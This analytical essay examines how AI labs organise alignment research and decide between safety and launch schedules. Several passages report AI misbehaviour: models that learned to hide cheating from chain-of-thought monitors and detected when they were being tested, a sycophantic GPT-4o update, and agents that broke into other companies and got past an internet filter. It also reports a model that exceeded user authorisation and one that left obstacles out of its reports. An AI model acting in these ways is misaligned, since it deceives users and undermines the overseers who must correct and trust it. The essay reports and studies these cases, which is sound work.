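TechCrunch's report on the closure of OpenAI's mission alignment team has circulated in two versions. In one, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), the team worked on keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". In the other, which Ftrain quotes, the team explained the company's mission to staff and the public, which fits Platformer's account. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* treats the team as the successor to the Superalignment team, which is probably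 a mistake encouraged by the name. Closing a seven-person team that explained the mission is almost no evidence of how much alignment research OpenAI does.

Much of that research concerns the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to monitor a stronger one for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught about 60% of the cheating when it saw only the stronger model's actions, and about 95% when it could also read the chain of thought, because the stronger model often wrote there that it was going to cheat.

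The researchers then penalised the model whenever the watcher found such a thought. This prevented some of the cheating, but much of the rest continued, and the model stopped writing down its intentions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the chain of thought is useful evidence only while nobody trains the model to make it look good. A lab that wants to use it for monitoring therefore can't also use it as a training target.

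OpenAI also trains models against scheming, which means secretly pursuing a different aim. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported training o3 to reason about a short set of rules against covert action before acting. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more when the researchers reduced that awareness. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to use outside tests.

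By October 2026 the work on monitoring had become part of a dispute inside OpenAI. The company fired three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that companies relying on such monitoring should not adopt developments that weaken it further. OpenAI did not accept this condition. It replied that it regards monitorability as a core part of its research and that preserving it needs a commitment from the whole industry, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

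Three employees fired by OpenAI say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The three dispute this, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes in some detail how the company decides on a release. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence for each launch that the framework covers, and can recommend release, ask for more tests, or ask for better protections. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, then makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group,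 which cannot block a decision by delaying.

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group. The group only gives advice, so this would mean giving it a veto, which it has never had under these rules.

OpenAI's other rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, does not change this. It rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI judges what is acceptable, and the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. Those details may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

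At OpenAI, one body above management can stop a release. In 2024 the company made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, according to its *Update on safety and security practices*. Peters reported that the committee had the authority to delay launches. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and under the Preparedness Framework the board can reverse management's decisions.

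This is a stronger formal check than Anthropic's trust, because it applies to individual launches. Its weakness is that the committee depends partly on what the company's leaders choose to emphasise when they brief it on safety tests before major releases. The researchers' letter might have told the committee's members something that the briefings had not, but they got it after the three had lost their jobs.

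### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has explained its approach at the greatest length. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues divide the dangers of very capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and harms from interactions among many people and systems. They focus on the first two.

Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers should first try to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In case this fails, they should also treat the model like an employee who might be disloyal, limiting its permissions and having its work checked. Both lines are alignment research in the broad sense, but only the first makes the model better behaved.

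DeepMind has a dedicated team for the alignment of very advanced AI. In 2025 it belonged to a larger group under Anca Dragan that also worked on the safety of Gemini, Google's main model. Dragan therefore oversaw both long-term research and product safety, and could move people between them.

That organisation's interpretability researchers published an unusually useful negative result in March 2025. They had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and released a large set for outsiders to use. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses this list as a few "features" chosen from many thousands, some of which match ideas that people recognise.

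The team tested whether these features helped with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared detectors built from the features with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the original numbers. The probe worked almost perfectly. The feature-based detectors did worse on kinds of prompt absent from their training data, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

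The team compared a fashionable method with an alternative that needs fewer resources, published the disappointing result and changed its plans. That is a good sign about the team, and one that can't be seen by counting safety papers.

It is less clear who can stop a DeepMind release. The company has an internal council on responsibility and safety, and another on very advanced AI, led by co-founder Shane Legg. But the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body, if any, can halt a launch independently of the executives. The institute recommends an executive risk officer, an independent audit and clear decision-making authority. DeepMind's updated safety framework now covers misalignment and the use of models inside the company.

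DeepMind also has less independence than it once wanted. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of negotiations over giving DeepMind a separate legal structure. DeepMind has no counterpart to OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust, so any outside check would have to come through the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and that board has many other things to oversee.

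### Meta

Meta's approach to safety has changed along with the way it releases models. Its older laboratory, FAIR, published its research openly, and from 2023 the company let people download the weights of its Llama models. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, so Meta offered separate protective tools for developers to run alongside the model.

LlamaFirewall, from 2025, is a safeguard against attackers who hide instructions in web pages that an AI agent may read and follow. One part of it uses a second model to check the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent is no longer doing what the user asked. Combined with a filter for suspicious text, this check reduced the success rate of attacks in one standard test from about 17.6% to 1.75%, though the agents also completed somewhat fewer tasks. The same check could also detect an agent that had drifted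 off its task without any attacker.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without making the weights public. By then the company had a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with its own director of alignment, Summer Yue. Meta published a new safety framework and a preparedness report with its test results. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with describing its risks in more detail and including loss of control, but asks for measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether the company follows the framework.

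Meta also reported that Apollo Research had found more awareness of being tested in Muse Spark than in any model it had examined before. Meta investigated and found early signs that this awareness affected behaviour in a small share of its alignment tests, but decided that this was no reason to hold the model back. Meta deserves credit for publishing the finding, but it also set the release schedule, so it was not independent when it judged the evidence and made the decision.

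Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so the board could not hold back a model for long against his wishes. The institute also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages former staff from speaking against the company. An employee who thought a launch was unsafe would have few places to take the complaint if Zuckerberg disagreed.

### xAI

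Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has long argued that the safest AI is one that tries as hard as possible to find the truth. On this view, alignment is mostly a matter of honesty. The August 2025 version of xAI's risk policy used the MASK benchmark to measure honesty and required a dishonesty rate below 50% for release.

This limit is extremely loose. A model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass, and xAI reported 43% for Grok 4. The Future of Life Institute keeps asking the other labs for measurable thresholds, but xAI's policy shows that a threshold also has to be strict enough that a plausible model could fail it.

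The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that connects a failed threshold to a decision about release. xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire, so it may have safety staff the reviewers did not know about. Any such staff have published very little. The company has not explained what they could do if they found a problem, and in practice Musk is the person who can stop a release.

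### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

The leading Chinese developers say less about alignment, and much of what they do publish concerns safeguards. In 2025, for example, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that label prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. One version checks an answer while the main model is still generating it. These labels are useful, but they do not show whether the main model has aims of its own.

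According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba divides the work between the team that builds its Qwen models and its security team. The institute finds Alibaba more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products. At the time of the institute's review, none of the three companies had published a safety framework. The institute attributes their ratings mostly to Chinese regulation, and in its recommendations it describes leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity".

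That is a fair criticism of their plans for very advanced AI, but it leaves out Chinese officials' power to keep a chatbot off the market, which hardly any Western regulator has. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company may have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rules are mainly about content, including a requirement to uphold "core socialist values", so officials are not checking whether a model conceals failed tests.

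Open weights make the gap more serious. In its R1 paper, published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The rating was well above that when DeepSeek added the "risk control system" that screens conversations on its own service. People who download the weights don't get this screening unless they build it themselves.

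DeepSeek deserves credit for being open about this difference. A lab that releases its model weights cannot recall them once people have copied them, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. These open-weight companies therefore have a stronger reason to do alignment work before launch, but they publish the least alignment research.

### Mistral

Mistral's leaders doubt that the most extreme risks are real. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was about creating God, and added, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI." In 2025 he told The Times of London that he worried more about people losing skills by relying too much on AI.

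If he is right, Mistral has no reason to pay for research on models that hide their goals. It would still need to train its models to report failed tests, since customers lose money when models don't report them. The company's position is at least consistent. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or stance on legislation.

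However, the argument depends on models staying well within human control, and Mensch made his remark before agents had broken into other companies' computers. The institute found no strategy for control or alignment at Mistral and asked it to improve its weak results on ordinary safety benchmarks, which do not depend on anyone's view of AGI. Mistral had published no full safety framework showing who can stop a release.

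### Labs without products

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, on the idea that a lab with nothing to sell might escape the pressure to launch. The company's website describes a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product, and promises to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead. Its founders wrote that their business model would leave the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

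Investors have reportedly given it a total of $8 billion on those terms, including $5 billion from Nvidia, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026), which cites The Economist. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so it gains if the company grows, whatever the company eventually releases.

Little else about the company's work is public. It has no model for outsiders to test, no system card, and no published body of alignment research. Of the four questions, outsiders can clearly answer what alignment is for, but they have almost no information on the other three. Sutskever's record in the field is some reason to take the project seriously, but it does not show whether most of his staff work on alignment or capability.

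His plan has also become less definite. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said there was value in letting the public see powerful AI, and that the company might release something sooner than it first intended. Its staff would then have to work to a launch date, as staff at other labs do.

Safe Superintelligence is one of a group of young research companies often called neolabs. Singh reports that investors put $23 billion into 29 of them over two years. Fewer than 35% of the 29 had released anything commercial, and slightly more than half had published code.

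Most of the labs are not alignment labs. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, already sells a tool for customising models. Conjecture's work is closer to alignment, and it has studied systems that would reason in ways people can follow.

A lab with no product has no customers who want a launch by a particular date, but it also lacks a useful source of evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have learned about many of their models' faults from people using them. A lab that releases nothing has to anticipate those faults or find them in its own tests, and outsiders can't check whether it has. It also has to satisfy its investors, who may become impatient after a few years without revenue.

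### A separate team or staff in every team

The main dispute over organisation among the large labs is whether alignment researchers should have their own team and budget or work inside the teams that build the models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gives the basic case for each. Safety staff who work beside the builders can catch problems earlier than staff who arrive at the end, after others have made many of the decisions that caused those problems. But they may also be less able to oppose the builders when a safe choice would delay a product.

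Suppose the lab in the invented case had no alignment team and had instead put three alignment researchers in the group that writes its coding tasks. In February, one of them notices that the model gets full reward for a summary that leaves out a failed test, and she changes the reward that afternoon. The finished model conceals failures in 1% of long tasks, and the lab releases it on the 14th without anyone asking for a three-week delay. The best argument for embedding alignment researchers is that they can fix such problems early, which is also much cheaper than retraining the model.

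But suppose her change lowers the coding score by two points, and her manager's bonus depends on that score. He tells her to leave the reward alone. She can argue, but he also writes her performance review. The fault stays in the model. Since the lab has no separate team to audit it, nobody measures how often the model conceals failures, and neither the public nor the company's executives ever see a figure. In the original case, the lab at least reported the 5% in the system card.

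Embedding researchers in product teams also makes long projects difficult. A single team of sixty researchers can put a dozen people on an interpretability project for two years, but if the sixty are spread across twenty product teams, they will mostly work on whatever is wrong with the next model. Marks and colleagues could not have run their audit with researchers spread out like this, because it needed one group to build a misaligned model and another to investigate it without knowing how it was misaligned.

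Builders may ignore a separate team's work even when it is excellent, as the head of alignment found in the original case. A separate team is also easy to close. Within 21 months OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams. Fortune (2024) reported that the AGI Readiness staff went to other teams. Each closure split up people who had worked together, even where they kept their jobs. An executive who wanted to cut the same work from twenty product teams would have to argue with each one, though he might also manage it quietly over a year.

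OpenAI's current arrangement could turn out well, because Glaese came from alignment and the merger gave an alignment researcher more say over training. But it also made her responsible for research progress, so she has to settle conflicts between the two jobs herself. If two executives held those jobs, their disagreements would at least reach someone above them, and there might be a record.

A sensible design probably uses both embedded staff and a separate team. Embedded staff are better at fixing faults in the next model, and a separate team is better at research on future models and at checking the embedded staff's work. The people who do the checking should report to someone who isn't also responsible for the launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group doesn't meet that condition, because the leaders who decide on launches choose its members every year. The board's committee does meet it,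 but has no publicly known research staff of its own who could repeat a test.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, thinks that culture matters more than any of this. In an essay quoted by Mowshowitz, Robinson writes that in three and a half years he never knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants labs to hire such people and to plan for human error with several layers of protection. Achiam, his former colleague, agreed with the core of the criticism. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has a stronger safety culture than other labs, but he has also met people there who seem confident that they can muddle through because they are better organised than their rivals.

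A lab's culture is hard to inspect from outside and can change with a few hires. A written power to delay a launch is easier to check, although Robinson is right that people can bypass any organisation chart. Experts from aviation would also need the power to delay a launch. An experienced crash investigator who joined the invented lab on the 3rd would have found the same 5% and lost the same argument.

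Labs are now trying a different kind of separation by bringing in people they do not employ. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access decided the result in Anthropic's auditing experiment, where the one team that failed could only talk to the model.

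## Decisions in which safety and schedule conflicted

In May 2024 OpenAI launched a model on the planned day, although its safety staff had to rush their tests. In September 2026 it gave up a launch planned for October because its researchers were unhappy with how the model behaved. Decisions like these are better evidence of a lab's priorities than headcount or an organisation chart, because the company had to choose between safety and schedule. Outsiders still need to know how serious the safety concern was, what the company gave up, and whether it stuck to its decision.

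Almost any company would stop some of its training after its agents had broken into another company's computers, so a pause of that kind is weak evidence of how much weight the company normally gives alignment. Delaying a model before anything has gone wrong is better evidence.

### GPT-4o's launch in May 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to announce it ahead of Google. Five months earlier, OpenAI had adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which required tests for catastrophic risks before a release. GPT-4o was the framework's first serious trial.

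According to the Washington Post, OpenAI squeezed these tests into about a week to meet a date its leaders had set, and invited staff to the launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one source told the Post. A member of the preparedness team said the team had completed the tests but the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. The Journal reported that the testing took nine days, and that safety staff worked 20 hours a day and could not double-check their results.

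OpenAI therefore launched the model based on a favourable but hurried result. The Journal reported that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's beliefs or talk them into something dangerous. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated persuasion as barely medium risk, and the framework allowed the company to release medium-risk models.

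If the August rating is right, the rushed tests gave the correct result. But nobody at OpenAI could have been sure of that in May, and a tester who had found a problem two days before the party would have struggled to get it postponed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a different choice in April 2025, when it prepared an update to GPT-4o's personality in ChatGPT. In a later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained the decision and was unusually frank about how the release went wrong.

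OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains these models with reinforcement learning. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. The addition was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

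An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If user ratings carry 40% of the weight, the honest answer gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so training favours flattery. The flattering answer scores higher whenever user ratings carry more than a third of the weight, even though the main signal hasn't changed and no engineer has decided to make the model flatter anyone.

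The update also included fresher data and made better use of what ChatGPT remembers about each user. OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it now thinks that together they may have caused the problem.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. The New York Times reported months later that these users were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. However, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone, and none had explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company's launch checks did not test for it.

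OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days later OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said of its decision to launch, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles.

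The mistake was understandable, because the testers had only a vague impression while their colleagues had numbers. But OpenAI had little to lose by waiting. The old version still worked, and the company had not promised the update by a particular day. Taking a week to find out what bothered the testers would have delayed slightly better ratings by a week. The case is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI trusted a popularity measure more than its own experts, but weak evidence that a deadline overrode safety.

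OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a launch over this sort of behaviour even when user comparisons looked good. The commitment didn't require OpenAI to give anything up at the time, but it would the next time users liked a model that the testers didn't.

### Safety documents that came after the launch

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its benchmark scores the same day, noting that the model had debuted at the top of Chatbot Arena. It published the model card, a shorter document similar to a system card, 22 days later.

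Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published the first card well before general availability, which came in June. But within days of the launch, Google had opened the experimental version to people with free Gemini accounts, so the model was widely available despite the label. The month after the launch, Meta also used the word "experimental" for the version of Llama 4 it had entered on the Arena.

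The first model card was six pages long and left out the results of tests under Google's safety framework. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at a summit in Seoul to be open about safety testing. Google replied that it had kept its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

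xAI took longer with Grok 4. The company launched it on 9 July 2025 in a livestream that featured record scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The day before, the existing version of Grok had posted praise of Hitler on X, which xAI later blamed on a change to the instructions around the model. The launch went ahead on schedule. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI publicly for releasing Grok 4 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, 42 days after the launch, including the 43% dishonesty rate that only just satisfied its own very loose limit.

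Hendrycks and Google may both be right that the work was done, since a late document doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. But by the time outsiders could read the results, millions of people were already using the models, so an objection could no longer prevent the release. Unless a company launched before its testing was complete, it could have published the results with a few days' work.

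In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3, a stricter level of protection, because tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that in 2023 the company had promised that, before it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, and the warning signs that a model was getting close to it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the policy in October 2024, and that the current version set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepts this but notes that the detailed warning signs were still missing.

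The damage was limited because Anthropic put the stricter protections on Opus 4 before releasing it. It did drop preparation for a later, more dangerous model. A lab under time pressure will find such work easiest to postpone, since the model it is about to launch doesn't need it.

### Pauses that followed an incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). In August OpenAI said that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

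OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted. The company lost training time during the pause, but outsiders can't tell whether the pause delayed Astra because they don't know the original planned launch date.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the decision to that incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. On either account, OpenAI was responding to something that had already happened.

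OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which it would judge for itself. It must have lifted at least part of the pause by November, because it released the GPT-6.2 models and their test results that month. By then it had also described new rules, including training its frontier models without live internet access. If OpenAI keeps to them, these rules matter more than the length of the pause, because two weeks without training would change nothing if OpenAI then went back to its old methods.

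Anthropic's pause began in similar circumstances. KTVU reports that the company reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, found that Claude had hacked three organisations, and disclosed this on 30 July without naming them. At the end of August, Anthropic said that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused for several weeks its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. The pause matters for alignment because a model rewarded for breaking out of a restriction in training may do it again in use.

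Anthropic launched models despite the pause. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical newsletter by a software developer, dates Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September. Some work on the environments apparently continued after the pause, because Mathur reports that Anthropic was still strengthening them at the end of November.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its Muse models had hacked another company while the security firm Irregular was testing the model. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given the model access to the internet. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present his company as careful. The breach may have caused the delay, or Meta may have found something else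 in its tests. Outsiders can't give Meta much credit for the delay without knowing what caused it or how long it lasted.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company found the fault in its own tests before any customer had the model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Its researchers found that the model was more persistent in finishing tasks but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release.

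This is the closest real case to the invented lab's choice between two snapshots. In both, a more capable model was ready, a deadline was approaching, and the objection concerned alignment. OpenAI sided with the people who objected. It gave up the October launch even though Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 less than a week earlier, which gave OpenAI a competitive reason to go ahead.

The circumstances also made it easier for OpenAI to decide against releasing the model. The company had already paused most work on its strongest models, and its agents had been in the news all summer. On the same day, the research group Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website, though it did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Releasing a model that ignored limits would have embarrassed OpenAI that week, even if its executives had no interest in alignment. The decision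 is therefore weaker evidence of the company's priorities than it would have been in a quieter month.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The new model has known faults, such as leaving obstacles out of its reports, but these don't show that it still has the fault in GPT-6.1. Saachi Jain had said only that GPT-6.1 did not meet "the bar". Because OpenAI has not published that bar, outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the model or accepted a different set of faults a month later.

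OpenAI may hold back more models in future. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (2026) reports that the company has adopted new safety requirements, which its spokesperson said could slow releases.

### What Anthropic delayed

News reports of Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disagree about what Anthropic had postponed. Johnson begins by reporting a six-week delay to the release of the latest model. Nolan (2026) also refers to a release in her headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but her article explains that the company had pushed back training. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguishes release from training, and passages from the essay show that she is right. Amodei describes three separate decisions.

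Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next generation of models by six weeks, from November to January. It said it wanted to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment. The models do not exist yet, so Anthropic was not withholding a finished one from release.

The company also "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", according to Amodei. He says the pause delayed some launches and will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. He does not say how long he expects the pause to last. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (2026) likewise treats the pause as a separate decision.

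Finally, Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Of these decisions, this one has had the least press coverage and most clearly concerned whether the company could trust its own model.

Anthropic paused some releases, but not all of them. Scripps News reports that the company had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months, and Tech Trenches dates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November. The pause may have started after that date, or it may cover only models more capable than those, and the word "recently" is consistent with either.

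If Anthropic withholds a model from customers but lets its researchers use it, the company loses revenue, while the model still speeds up work on the next one and can still do harm from inside the company. In late November, Mills (2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to Daily Sabah's summary, staff were debating whether future frontier models should stay internal, and some wanted their companies to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. By that standard, limiting internal use was a more serious precaution than delaying a launch.

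### Did Anthropic choose the training delay freely?

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, according to Amodei, neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. If so, the delay was precautionary. Anthropic still had recent reasons to be cautious, because Claude had broken into three organisations over the preceding summer.

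Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company decides when its preparations are good enough, and it alone reports whether the delay happened.

The newsletter Tech Trenches supplies the best evidence that the delay is real. On 26 October, before its shares were listed, Anthropic filed a prospectus stating that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, and Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed. Anthropic disclosed the decision before the planned start in November, so it did not invent the delay to excuse a missed deadline. It could still have expected the run to be late for technical reasons.

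The decision was therefore more than a month old when Amodei's essay made headlines. Business Today's *Stop training new models* (2026) had also mentioned it on 25 November, describing it as a way to strengthen security. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus gave only one reason, to protect the weights from theft. Amodei added alignment as a reason in his essay. Security may have been the main reason, with alignment work filling the extra time, in which case the delay is weaker evidence of how Anthropic ranks alignment than the headlines suggested.

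Some of the work during the delay concerns alignment. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. Before using significant new algorithms in training, it is also checking whether they are safe and whether they would make a model harder to monitor. It makes sense to do this work before a run, when faults are still easy to fix. The security work includes replacing outside software with Anthropic's own, and the company says it has fixed more than 18,000 flaws in its internal systems.

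### What six weeks costs

At the pace of 15 points a year on Epoch's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points. Anthropic may be moving faster than the industry was when that pace was measured. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On that estimate, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, which makes the equivalent delay about eight to eighteen weeks.

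A six-week training delay will probably delay the launch by less than six weeks, because work done during that time can speed up later steps. Business Today reports that smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, so the next run may start later but with better methods. The company can also use the chips for other work in the meantime.

Anthropic gave up more in an earlier case. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the public, mainly because of the risk of misuse. Tech Trenches also reports that, despite the delay, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day it was announced in April.

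Anthropic held back Mythos, a finished model that customers wanted, for four months. That decision is stronger evidence that the company will accept a commercial loss than its decision to start a training run six weeks late. Both decisions are better evidence about safeguards and security than about alignment.

In the November essay, Amodei claims that at many points Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this is sometimes true, but adds that at other times the company doesn't make such sacrifices, and that sometimes it has less choice than it appears to.

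### The staff transfers

Anthropic's reassignment of more than 100 additional technical employees is large compared with any public estimate of its safety staff. It would nearly double Glass.ai's March count of 119, but the actual percentage increase is probably smaller because Anthropic said that count was much too low.

Nolan reports that the dozens of people who moved earlier will work in their new areas indefinitely. Constantin reports that the new group includes several of the most senior people from the capability teams. Moving these senior people disrupts Anthropic more than moving the same number of new recruits would, because they know how the training works and other people depend on their decisions. It could also help the most, since many alignment faults start in the rewards and data that they used to manage.

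Some of the transferred staff are moving to safeguards, which also helps Anthropic commercially. The company has said that it paused general releases because its misuse classifiers are weak, so improving them would help it launch its next product. That work is worth doing, but a lab that cared only about sales would do it too. The number of staff who moved to alignment would be better evidence of Anthropic's priorities, but the announcement did not give that number separately.

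In early December the training delay is still in force, and Amodei has said he may extend it in January. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not given such evaluators all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. Even limited access might let someone outside management confirm the day pretraining starts and check in the summer whether the senior staff are still in their new jobs.

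### The cases compared

As far as the public accounts show, company management made every decision in this table.

| Decision | What came first | Safety evidence | What the company gave up | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Launch | Favourable but rushed tests | Time to check the results | System card in August rated persuasion medium |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | User ratings | Testers felt something was off | Further testing | OpenAI withdrew it within days |
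| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Launch | Google said it had tested the model | Outside scrutiny at launch | First model card after 22 days |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Launch | An adviser said xAI had run tests | Outside scrutiny at launch | Model card after 42 days |
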